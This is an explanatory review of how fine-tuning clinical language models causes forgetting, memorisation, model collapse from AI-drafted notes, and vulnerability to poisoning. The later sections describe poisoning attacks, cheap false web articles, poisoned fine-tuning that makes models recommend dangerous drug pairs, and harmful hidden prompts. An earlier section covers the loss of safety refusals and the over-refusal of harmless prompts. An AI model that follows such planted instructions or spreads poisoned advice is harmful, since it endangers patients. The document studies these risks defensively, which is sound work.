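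The main model was T5-base, a small language model. The team measured its average accuracy on all ten tasks at the end of the training sequence. They also measured backward transfer, which is the average change in accuracy on the first nine tasks from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence. The table shows averages over the eight task orders for eight of the eleven methods.

| Method | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
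| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one task at a time | 28.5% | −46.1 points |
| O-LoRA, a LoRA variant | 42.1% | −34.4 points |
| EWC | 48.1% | −26.3 points |
| L2 penalty | 59.1% | −16.6 points |
| Replay | 60.3% | −10.7 points |
| GEM, which blocks updates that raise the loss on stored examples | 70.9% | −4.3 points |
| Adapters | 72.5% | Not reported |
| Training on all tasks together | 76.1% | Not applicable |

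After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's average accuracy was between 19% and 36%, depending on the order of the tasks. Guessing among the allowed answers would score 50% on two of the tasks and about 33% on a third, so an average of 19% suggests that the model had started answering old questions with labels from newer tasks. It may still have retained some of the knowledge, so some of the loss may not be permanent. Forgetting was worst for assigning topics to papers, where an answer counted as correct only if every topic matched.

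Replay did fairly well given that it stored only five examples per task. If a hospital can legally keep hundreds, its model would probably forget less. EWC did worse than the simpler L2 penalty in every task order, so its estimates of which weights matter did not help here.

Replay-based methods used roughly four to nine times as many GPU-hours as ordinary fine-tuning. Training on all the data together used about twice as many as ordinary fine-tuning with T5-base and six times as many with a four-billion-parameter model. If a hospital still has all its old data, training on everything again may take fewer GPU-hours than replay and be more accurate, although the hospital would have to repeat the full training at each update.

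These results don't predict how much a hospital's own model would forget. The ten tasks differ much more than two successive years of discharge notes do, and none of the datasets consists of hospital notes. The largest model had four billion parameters, which is small for 2026. That model forgot much less with many of the methods, but GEM dropped to 55.6% in the one task order the team tried. A developer can't assume that the best remedy for one model will work on another.

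### What happens to general abilities

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can remove abilities that tests of that task don't measure. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning improved models on the tasks in their training data but lowered their scores for general capabilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. In the worst of three nutrition examples, the rate at which the model acknowledged that a query was not about food fell from 99.6% to 10.7% after fine-tuning, a drop that a test containing only food questions would have missed.

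*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), by contrast, found no catastrophic forgetting after continued pretraining on clinical text. The researchers tested their adapted models on German versions of general benchmarks covering school science, mathematics, common sense and broad academic knowledge, and several models improved slightly.

The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. Most of the German benchmarks are multiple-choice, while the nutrition test measures whether a model detects questions outside its intended use. A model could keep its knowledge of science and still lose the ability to detect such questions. A hospital needs to test both abilities, since a clinician may ask a summarising tool a question it was never meant to answer.

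### Losing the ability to refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this even if the new data contains nothing harmful. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated this as a kind of forgetting. They first trained models on 10,000 prompts, of which half were harmful and half only sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on mathematics problems, film reviews or computer code. In the poisoned version, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful requests with harmful answers.

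The attack success rate here is the share of harmful test requests that got an unsafe answer. The name is misleading for models trained on clean data, because nobody attacked their training. The results below are for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters.

| Fine-tuning method and data | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, clean | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC, clean | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
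| Dark experience replay, clean | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary, 10% harmful | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| Dark experience replay, 10% harmful | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

Dark experience replay stores old safety prompts with the original model's raw output scores, and penalises the new model for moving away from those scores. It kept nearly all refusals with a set of stored prompts only 5% as large as the new dataset. With 50 stored prompts instead of 250, the attack success rate after training on poisoned mathematics data was still only 3.5%. EWC did much worse on mathematics, and on code it also cut the share of programming problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%.

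With clean data, dark experience replay lowered mathematics accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%. After training on poisoned mathematics data, the protected model also refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model. In a hospital, a model that refuses too often could fail to tell a doctor treating an overdose how much of the drug is fatal.

Models trained with Learning without Forgetting, a method that keeps internal representations close to the original ones and stores no safety prompts, refused only 3.0% of the harmless prompts. Their attack success rate was 2.7% with 10% harmful data and 55.6% with 20%. The 2.7% figure deserves some caution because Alssum and colleagues report identical scores for this method on clean and 10% harmful data in both mathematics and film reviews, which may be a copying error.

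All of these methods protect refusals during fine-tuning. The team also tried to restore them afterwards by combining the weights of the safe model and the fine-tuned one. For the model fine-tuned on clean mathematics data, this reduced the attack success rate from 66.0% to 16.0%, which recovered much of the lost safety but less than replay did. None of the tasks was clinical. Clean data affected safety differently for film reviews and mathematics, so a hospital would have to measure the effect of fine-tuning on its own notes.

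### Comparing medical and general models

If medical training causes forgetting, medical models might make more errors than general ones. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compared seven general and four medical models on seven tasks. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false, inconsistent or unsupported by evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points).

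The gap is large, but it doesn't show that medical training made the models worse. The general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time, which scored 87.6% without special prompting. The medical group included MedGemma, which scored between 28.6% and 61.9%, but Google built it on the much smaller Gemma 3. Medical models can also be built on older general models. Meditron, for example, started from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. A newer general model may score higher than an older medical model even if medical training improved the medical model.

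Physicians who reviewed the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, and fewer to missing knowledge. Larger and newer models tend to reason better, so size and age could explain much of the difference. To isolate the effect of medical training, researchers have to compare the same model before and after that training.

Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) compared MedGemma with Gemma 3 in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, and medical training mostly helped. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, the four-billion-parameter version of MedGemma scored 64.1%, while Gemma 3 of the same size scored 52.4%. Physicians rated 15.4% of MedGemma's answers to open questions as inaccurate, compared with 18.5% for Gemma 3. In an outside evaluation on hard questions that required telling a correct answer from a plausible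 false one, MedGemma scored 0.50 and Gemma 3 scored 0.09.

The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar material. MedGemma was trained on other questions from MedQA but none from MedXpertQA, where the score rose only from 11.6% to 14.2%. The difference in the physicians' ratings was also small, about 12 of 390 ratings (three physicians rated each of 130 questions). Google developed both models and ran most of the tests.

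MedGemma forgot a little. Its score on college biology fell from 77.8% to 70.8%, and it did slightly worse than Gemma 3 on general benchmarks. The training recipe probably limited these losses. When the team trained the language part of the model, medical images and their captions had a weight of only about 12% in the mixture, and the rest was Gemma 3's original data. Most hospitals could not copy this large-scale replay exactly, because few developers publish their original training data.

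*MedVH*, a study of models that process both images and text, found that medical models scored better than general ones on medical tasks but hallucinated more. As with the larger comparison, the difference may partly reflect the choice of models. Still, the finding is a reason for hospitals to test for hallucinations separately, even when a new model scores higher on diagnosis.

### Memorised records and accuracy

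Fine-tuning on real hospital records can improve a model's diagnoses but also make it memorise its training data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to list diagnoses from a patient's history and lab results. They trained it on 10,000 records from a set of 13,000, all of patients admitted through the emergency department at Yale New Haven Health System between 2014 and 2024.

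After fine-tuning, the model's first diagnosis was correct in 54.8% of test cases, up from 48.6%. Accuracy increased by 11.0% in cardiology and 12.6% in nephrology. The team used only one record per patient, so the model could not have gained by recalling a test patient's earlier visit. The improvement is good evidence that clinical fine-tuning can help, and it agrees with the NYU result that a hospital model's predictions stayed near chance until fine-tuning. However, the team divided the records at random, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement would remain for patients from later years.

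Li and colleagues measured memorisation by giving the model the start of a training record and checking whether it reproduced at least the next 30 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly. When given 50 tokens, the model did this for 2.3% of records after fine-tuning and for none before. When given 500 tokens, it did so for 28.2% after fine-tuning, but also for 7.2% before. The original model had never trained on these records, so some matches must come from standard phrases or from repetition of the prompt.

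The fine-tuned model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information, including 901 names, across 10,000 outputs. The team had left identifiers in the training records to measure this risk. Most of the items were dates or ages, and a model could sometimes produce the correct age without having memorised it.

Memorisation and accuracy increased together in this experiment, so memorisation alone does not show that a model has become worse at diagnosis. But very high memorisation is a warning sign. The released version of PMC-LLaMA, an earlier medical model, reproduced 30-token passages from 18.2% of the MedQA training questions it was tested on, compared with 3.0% when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model again themselves. The released version often repeated itself and hallucinated, and it had done poorly on independent benchmarks. A likely cause is overfitting, in which a model learns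 its training examples too closely and handles new cases badly. To reduce this risk, the team stopped training the Yale model when its loss on separate validation records no longer improved.

Memorised text can also survive later training. Meditron reproduced 50-token passages from 8.9% of the clinical guidelines in its pretraining data before fine-tuning on exam questions, and from 7.9% afterwards. The passages were largely the same, with an overlap of 72% for short prompts and 87% for the longest. The exam questions did not contradict the guidelines, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a hospital trains a model on a revised rule. But a hospital should check whether the old rule still appears in the answers, because a model can get worse at a task and still reproduce outdated text word for word.

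## Experiments on training with AI-written records

Many hospital notes now begin as a language model's draft, so developers who train a new model on recent records are training it partly on an older model's output. Repeating this over several model versions can lead to model collapse. Researchers have produced severe collapse in medical text, but mostly in experiments where synthetic text replaced all the real notes and no clinician corrected it.

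### From draft to training data

After a clinician signs an AI-drafted note, it stays in the record with notes that people typed. Staff who later export notes for training can't tell which ones AI drafted unless the software has marked where the text came from.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a national survey answered by 2,203 hospitals. In 2025, 73% of hospitals used software that drafts notes from consultations, and 34% used AI to write discharge summaries. Overall, 77% used some form of generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its doctors have the tool, so the share of notes that begin as AI drafts could be much lower. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports that more than half of US physicians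 use AI daily, but that figure includes uses such as searching the medical literature.

AI-drafted notes also tend to be longer, according to a study that Wong (2026) summarises in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*. An AI-drafted note would therefore add more words to a training set than a typed one.

Some AI text enters the record without any hospital software. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 professionals at a Romanian hospital. Of these, 56 used AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation at least weekly. They estimated that they checked 70% of drafts line by line, but people tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share may be lower. Almost two-thirds of these users had come across an error that could have affected a patient, and those who trusted the tools more checked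 fewer drafts.

Developers train models on large numbers of clinical encounters. *The new narrative medicine* cites a figure of more than 10 million from the product page of DAX Copilot, a note-drafting tool. That figure doesn't show how many of the notes began as AI drafts.

### How rare findings disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse with a paper in *Nature* in 2024, and amended its mathematics in an *Author Correction* (2025). The basic mechanism needs only chance. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real notes mentions a certain finding, and a model learns this rate exactly. It then writes 1,000 notes, each with a 0.1% chance of mentioning the finding. The probability that none of them does is:

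0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

In that case, a second model trained only on these notes has no example of the finding to learn from. It will leave the finding out of its own notes, and a third model can't recover it either. (A model that starts from general pretraining may still know the word, but not when a note should contain it.)

If the finding survives the first round, it may appear in one or more notes, and the second model is trained on notes with that new rate. The probability that the finding has disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds, 63% after three and 69% after four. Over many repetitions, the average stays at one note per 1,000, so in the runs where the finding survives four rounds, it becomes too common, appearing in about three notes per 1,000 on average.

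Larger sets slow the loss. With 5,000 notes in each round, about five initially mention the finding, and the probability of losing it within four rounds is only about 15%.

Real models can lose rare findings much faster, because developers usually set them to favour probable words. One such setting is the temperature, T. If the model is choosing between two words, the temperature changes the odds of the rarer one as follows:

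new odds = old odds^(1/T)

At T = 1, the odds stay the same. At T = 0.7, odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 19,000. If the next model learns those odds and writes at the same temperature, they become about 1 to 1.3 million. This calculation assumes that a single word decides whether the finding appears, but it shows how a modestly lower temperature can nearly eliminate a rare finding in two rounds. Many systems also restrict the choice to the most probable words, which can exclude a rare word completely.

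Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, confirmed the effect of temperature by training models repeatedly on synthetic children's stories. The models got worse faster when the stories were generated at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. A third cause is that no model fits its training data perfectly, so each round of training adds new errors to the inherited ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the result as a progressive loss of information about the real data.

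### Five generations of synthetic notes

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed medical experiments in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They fine-tuned a first model, generation 0, on real notes and had it write the same number of synthetic notes. They trained generation 1 only on those synthetic notes, generation 2 only on generation 1's output, and so on up to generation 4. Every generation started from the same base model, so the decline could not be explained by forgetting that accumulated over successive updates.

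The team used GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, for 216,307 chest X-ray reports and 790 notes from several specialties. The team used Qwen3-8B, a newer model with eight billion parameters, for 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients. The table shows the results for the 790 notes.

| Generation | Unique words | Unique medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
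| 0 (real notes) | 18,970 | 656 | 17.48 |
| 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 80.72 |
| 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 213.61 |
| 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440.49 |
| 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 786.62 |

The last model was as uncertain about the next word in a real note as if it were guessing among 787 equally likely words. Part of the early loss of medical terms came from the synthetic text being shorter rather than from collapse, since a shorter text contains fewer different terms. The ratio of unique words to all words implies that the real notes contained about 447,000 words and the first synthetic set about 260,000. But the number of medical terms still halved between generations 1 and 4, even though the later synthetic sets were slightly longer than the first.

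The starting model was also weak. The team had only 632 notes to train it on, and after one round its perplexity on real notes had more than quadrupled. A stronger model trained on more notes would probably degrade less in each round, though the experiment can't show by how much.

The X-ray reports became even more uniform. Their vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and 95% of the reports in the last generation followed one narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample.

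In another experiment, He and colleagues gave a larger version of GPT-2 each patient's diagnoses and medications and had it write discharge instructions. Phrases giving practical advice, such as when to take a medicine or return to hospital, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words. The instructions also had less and less to do with the patient. Giving the models this information did not prevent collapse, because each model learned from synthetic instructions that already made poor use of it.

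### More words, less medicine

In the glaucoma notes, terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent over the generations, and terms for drugs and procedures became 69.1% less frequent, even though the vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456 words.

Vocabulary size is the number of different words in a text, relevant or not. If a model replaces the glaucoma drug timolol in ten notes with ten unrelated new words, the vocabulary grows by nine words, but the notes no longer name the treatment. He and colleagues found that irrelevant, non-medical words increasingly displaced clinical ones, so a hospital that tracked only vocabulary size would have concluded that the notes were getting richer.

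It is less clear why this happened with Qwen3-8B and not with GPT-2. Qwen3-8B has learned from far more general text, so it may have more unrelated words to use as the training notes lose their medical content. The team also used a setting that discourages a model from repeating words within a note, which pushes it towards new ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the team used the same setting for the discharge instructions, and the vocabulary of those instructions shrank.

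### X-ray reports that miss the disease

The worst results came from R2GenGPT, which writes reports from chest X-rays. He et al. used 9,781 real images in every generation and replaced only the reports. By generation 4, only 0.9% of the reports were unique, or about 88 different texts in total. The false reassurance rate, the team's measure of reports that state "no acute findings" although the image shows a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Average sensitivity for five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%.

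The model mainly left findings out. About 20% of reports contained invented findings, and this share stayed stable. The omissions were probably made worse by beam search, which looks for the most probable wording of a whole passage and doesn't sample from the alternatives. If the model assigns a finding a 30% probability in every image, beam search can leave it out of every report, and the next generation then learns from reports in which it never occurs.

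Some of the paper's figures for this experiment conflict:

| Change from generation 0 to 4 | Main text | Figure captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall safety score | Down 70% | Down 55%, from 0.843 to 0.381 |
| Reports classed as normal | 40.1% to 95.2% | 60% to 95% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) detection | 82% to 30%, and elsewhere 34.2% to 95.2% | 34.2% to 95.2% |

If the two safety scores in the caption are right, the correct fall is 55%. The two starting values for normal reports add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share of abnormal reports.

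The pneumothorax figures are harder to reconcile. The 95.2% can't be sensitivity, because that finding alone would raise the average over five findings to at least 19%, and the reported average is 8%. It also can't be the share of reports that diagnose a collapsed lung if 95.2% of reports are normal. A plausible explanation is that the count included reports with the phrase "no pneumothorax", which is common in normal reports. The fall from 82% to 30% fits the other results much better.

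The false reassurance rate of 40.3% is also hard to interpret. If 95% of reports were normal, the rate is plausible as a share of all reports, but it would be too low as a share of patients with critical findings, unless the team counted only certain phrases as reassurance. The model clearly got much worse at detecting disease, but 40.3% is not a reliable estimate of the risk to a patient with a critical finding.

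The team also trained a model that generates X-rays instead of describing them. Over four generations, the share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to about 70%, and the apparent ages clustered around 60.

### What the physicians changed

He and colleagues also asked two physicians to edit 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were acceptable. Each of 25 patients had four summaries, one from each of four generations, and the physicians didn't know which generation each summary came from.

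For the model trained on real summaries, the edits amounted to 56.8% of the text, and the physicians kept 59.1% of what the model had written. These two figures are calculated differently, so they don't add up to 100%. After one round of training on synthetic text, the edits rose to 65.4% and the physicians kept 47.7%. For the last two generations, the edits averaged 87.6% and the physicians kept less than 22%.

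The trend is convincing because the same patients appear in every generation and the two physicians agreed fairly well. But more than half the text needed changing even when the model was trained on real summaries. Few hospitals would use such a tool, and a better one would start the cycle with far fewer errors.

The team concludes that informal review can't be relied on, because collapsed models still write fluently and busy clinicians may miss the errors. That may well be true, but the experiment didn't test it, since the physicians had been asked to correct every summary. They rewrote most of the bad ones. The experiment also trained later models on the uncorrected drafts, whereas a hospital's next training set would contain the versions physicians signed.

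### Real data, more data or better data

He and colleagues then used GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports to test three ways to slow the collapse: mixing real reports into each generation's training data, increasing the amount of synthetic text, and filtering the data for quality. Perplexity on real reports started at about 5.4.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports, generation 4 | Compared with the start |
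| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports | 211.5 | 39 times |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 64 times |
| 25% real | 8.19 | 1.5 times |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.09 | 1.5 times |
| 50% real | 6.81 | 1.3 times |
| 75% real | 6.21 | 1.1 times |

By this measure, 25% real data removed almost all of the damage. The team drew new real reports for every generation, so a rare finding missing from one draw could return in the next. If a finding appears in 1 of 1,000 real notes and the synthetic notes always omit it, a mix with 25% real notes would still include it in about 1 of 4,000 training notes each round. The model would keep getting new examples of the finding, though fewer than it should.

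The models' own reports did not recover nearly as well. With 25% real data, the last generation used only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 used by the model trained on synthetic text alone. Even when perplexity is low, the settings used to generate text can limit a model's output to a few stock phrases. A hospital therefore needs to check both what a model writes and how well it predicts real text.

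Adding more synthetic text did not prevent collapse. He and colleagues conclude that it made collapse worse, but the evidence for this is mixed. Perplexity was higher with more text, yet the models kept more medical terms (30 instead of 18, from 68 at the start) and a slightly larger vocabulary. The perplexity of 211.5 also has a standard deviation of 209, which is larger than the difference in perplexity between the two conditions.

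The filter compared each synthetic report with its ten most similar real reports and kept the 75% of synthetic reports that were closest to real ones. Among the real reports, it prioritized the most unusual, to preserve rare cases. Filtering raised the vocabulary from 43 to 93 words, which is still far too few for a radiologist, and barely changed perplexity. Prioritizing unusual reports is also risky, because a report can be unusual due to a mistake rather than a rare disease.

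The team recommends using at least 50% to 75% real data. The text results support this only weakly, since most of the improvement in perplexity came with the first 25%. The imaging results support it better, since 25% real data did not reduce the distortion in the age distribution of generated X-rays, but 50% and 75% did.

These tests also show how collapse could become silent degradation. The model trained only on synthetic reports had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own output, which means it was almost certain of every word. If a hospital tested it on a random sample of the same AI-written batch, it would look nearly perfect. On real reports, its perplexity was 211.5. (The paper gives two different sets of perplexities for the mixed models' own output, but the values for real reports agree.)

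### Replacing or accumulating data

In their main experiments, He and colleagues discarded all earlier data in every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that developers more often add new data to what they already have. They compared the two approaches by training small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a large collection of simple stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which the team either used to replace the previous data or added to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

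Error on the original stories rose in every setup with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Because accumulation also means more training data, the team tested whether quantity alone explained the difference. Models trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly. This is consistent with the medical tests, where larger synthetic sets also failed.

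A simplified mathematical model shows why old data helps so much. Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a series of linear regressions, each trained on outputs from the one before. If c is the error of the first model, trained on real data, then the error of the nth model is:

replacing data: c × n

accumulating data: at most c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The error grows without limit when new data replaces the old, but never exceeds about 1.65c when data accumulates, however many models follow. With accumulation, the fifth model learns from five batches, so random errors in the newest batch shift its weights only about a fifth as much and add about a twenty-fifth as much squared error. The fifth model's error is 5c with replacement and at most 1.46c with accumulation. If it instead learns from five times as much new synthetic data and nothing older, the error is about 2.28c and keeps growing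 slowly with further rounds.

The results on accumulation contradict the claim in *Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) that training on synthetic data inevitably leads to collapse. A medical review, *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which replacing real data reliably caused collapse, while keeping it could maintain stable performance. The review recommends limiting the ratio of synthetic to real data and keeping a set of real examples out of training.

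*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even when a model avoids collapse, accumulated synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. In experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model that generated images of faces slowly got worse as synthetic data accumulated, and it stopped producing details such as glasses. Such minor features correspond to rare findings in medicine.

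The story experiments also provide little evidence about rare findings, which hardly affect a model's average error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the "real" stories, at a kindergarten reading level, and these stories contain much less variety than hospital notes.

Where a hospital falls between these two extremes depends on its archive. Suppose the archive starts in 2003, like the one behind NYU's Lang1, the hospital writes the same number of notes every year, and a model drafts every note from 2024 on. At the end of 2033, people would have written 21 of the 31 years of notes, or 68%. If the hospital fine-tuned a model only on the latest year of notes, people would have written none of the notes used for fine-tuning.

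Developers who drop outdated notes to deal with drift may also lose their best protection against collapse. But old notes protect only the knowledge they contain. For example, the rare side effects of a drug first prescribed in 2026 appear only in notes from the years when a model was drafting many of the notes.

### What clinicians' corrections might change

Unlike the synthetic text in these experiments, each hospital note describes a real patient whom a clinician has seen. A note-drafting tool also takes the consultation as input, so a rare diagnosis the doctor says aloud can enter the draft. The X-ray and discharge experiments suggest that real input is not enough to prevent performance loss if the training examples don't reflect it. Corrected notes would make better examples, but neither experiment used them.

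Clinicians' corrections could greatly slow the loss of findings without stopping it. Suppose 1,000 patients have a rare finding, and each new model omits it from 10% of the notes that would otherwise have included it. Without corrections, 656 notes still contain the finding after four rounds of retraining. If clinicians check 70% of drafts, as the Romanian users estimated, and restore every omission in those drafts, only 3% of the mentions disappear in each round, and 885 notes still contain the finding after four rounds.

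*Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* provides some evidence that retraining a model on its own uncorrected output can make it less accurate. The model outlines the spinal cord in scans, and its developers normally have people correct the failed outlines before retraining. When they retrained it on its own outlines without these corrections, the new model underestimated the size of the spinal cord in healthy people, and its measurements varied more between types of scan. However, outlines are easier to check than notes because the reviewer can see the scan underneath.

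Shih acknowledges that his account of when and how collapse would occur if clinicians review the text is still a theoretical extrapolation. He gives the example of a scan report that measures a tumour correctly but describes it as normal tissue. A careful reader could catch that error because it is on the page. Omissions, which were the X-ray model's main failure, are harder to catch because a clinician reading a short, fluent note has to remember what the patient said to notice that something is missing.

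## Poisoning experiments on medical language models

Most of the damage described so far was accidental. The harm an attacker can do deliberately depends on which part of the training they can reach. An attacker who can only publish web pages may still influence pretraining. One who supplies fine-tuning examples can change how the model answers one kind of question, and one who trains a model and gives it away controls all of its training. Researchers have tested each of these attacks on medical models, but in the experiments below they never inserted false notes into a hospital's records and then retrained a model as a hospital would.

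### False articles in web text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining on web text, which happens long before a hospital adapts a model to its own notes. They assumed an attacker who cannot access the developer's computers but can publish false medical articles that the developer may later collect as training data.

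The team simulated this attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. Most of its mentions of medical terms come from PubMed research articles and abstracts, which would be hard to falsify, but a significant share comes from Common Crawl, a copy of the open web that nobody checks for accuracy.

GPT-3.5 generated the false articles, which looked like research but contradicted accepted medical guidance. One example, according to NYU Langone, was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* puts the cost of 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, at less than $100.

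The team then trained its own models from scratch. Seven had 1.3 billion parameters and were each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text for six of these models, and the seventh was clean. The team also trained models with four billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, with a much smaller share of false articles. Human reviewers judged whether hundreds of medical passages written by the clean and poisoned models were harmful.

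For the larger models, 0.001% of the training tokens was the smallest dose that significantly increased the share of harmful passages. That is about one million tokens, which would cost less than $4 to generate at the price above. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful at this dose. This figure has to be compared with the clean model's rate, because a model this small gives dangerous answers even without poisoning.

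Kowatek also quotes the team's estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters would take 40,000 articles, again for less than $100. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model the team poisoned had four billion parameters. The team poisoned only models it had trained itself, although NYU Langone describes the experiment as an attack on GPT-4 and Llama 2. The estimate also holds only if a larger training set needs proportionally more false text, whereas *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. The $100 covers only writing the articles, which the attacker must still get into the training set and past the developer's filters.

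Further training on accurate text did not clearly repair the damage. The team took a model poisoned at 0.1% and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers, going through the set ten times, but found no significant fall in harmful output. Neither instructing a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence nor giving it related PubMed abstracts helped significantly. Both of these tests were weak because the models had never been trained to follow instructions. The test with abstracts also used only about 30 prompts, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

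The main risk to a hospital from this attack is starting with a model that is already poisoned. Fine-tuning that model on accurate notes may not correct the false information it learned, especially about subjects the notes rarely mention. The hospital is also unlikely to find the problem by reading the original training data. Goh and colleagues consider expert screening of such large datasets impractical and prohibitively expensive. In Alber and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on medical benchmarks.

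### Falsified answers about real patients

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used data closer to a hospital's own. It came from 1,200 discharge notes in MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care records from one US hospital between 2001 and 2012. GPT-4 shortened each note and wrote a normal and a harmful answer to each of three questions about the patient: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. In the harmful answers, GPT-4 discouraged vaccination, added a dangerous pair of drugs or ordered unnecessary scans.

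The team fine-tuned models on either the normal or the harmful answers for 1,000 patients and tested them on the other 200. In this design, the attacker controls the entire fine-tuning set and then distributes the finished model. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Before fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.06% | 99.50% | 20.40% |
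| Dangerous drug pair | 1.00% | 0.50% | 60.20% |
| Ultrasound | 43.28% | 49.50% | 97.01% |
| CT scan | 64.18% | 75.00% | 92.04% |
| X-ray | 60.20% | 71.50% | 98.01% |
| MRI | 29.85% | 45.50% | 97.01% |

The effect of poisoning is the difference between the last two columns, because fine-tuning on clean data also changed the answers. For example, it raised the share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended an MRI from 30% to 46%, so only the further rise to 97% is due to the false answers in the training data.

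The vaccine result mostly shows how much control the attacker had. The patients were in hospital years before COVID-19 existed, so their records can't show who should have had the vaccine. The normal answers came from GPT-4, which recommended the vaccine to every test patient, while the unmodified Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters recommended it to only 8%. The drug result is a better measure of harm because doctors would normally avoid combining the two drugs, a blood thinner and a painkiller that increases the risk of bleeding.

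Yang and colleagues found manipulated answers that gave dangerous advice for patients with certain conditions, such as ibuprofen for people with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The answers also gave medical reasons for this advice, so a non-specialist would find it harder to reject.

The other seven models were at least as easy to manipulate on these two questions. After poisoned fine-tuning, they recommended the drug pair for 74% to 95% of patients and the vaccine for 1% to 13%. Llama 3.3, the newest open model in the group, had the highest rate for the drug pair, so a newer model is not necessarily harder to poison. (One of the paper's figures is probably a misprint. It gives an MRI rate of 7.06% for the poisoned PMC-LLaMA, with a confidence interval of 82% to 91%.)

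An attacker could get a similar result without training the model. When the team added harmful instructions to GPT-4o's hidden prompt, the model recommended the drug pair for 61% of patients, almost the same share as after poisoned fine-tuning. A hospital that finds such a prompt can easily delete it, as it could a false document in a retrieval system.

The poisoned models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from PMC-Patients, a collection drawn from published medical articles, so their behavior did not depend on the style of critical-care notes. However, the hidden prompt with harmful instructions changed GPT-4's vaccine advice much less on these summaries than on critical-care notes. Yang and colleagues think this is because many published cases describe the patient's recovery, which leaves less room to argue that a vaccine would cause complications.

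### Why the share of false answers matters

Yang and colleagues also mixed normal and harmful answers in different proportions. Bad recommendations became more common as the harmful share increased. This effect kept growing for vaccines and ultrasound scans but levelled off at about 75% for CT scans and X-rays. The GPT models were somewhat less affected than Llama 2, but the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 had similar curves, so size alone gave little protection.

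A simple calculation shows why this kind of attack takes so much false data. Suppose a share p of the training answers recommends the dangerous drug pair, and nothing in the notes indicates which patients will get that answer. If the model recommends the pair with probability q, its average loss is:

loss(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so q = p

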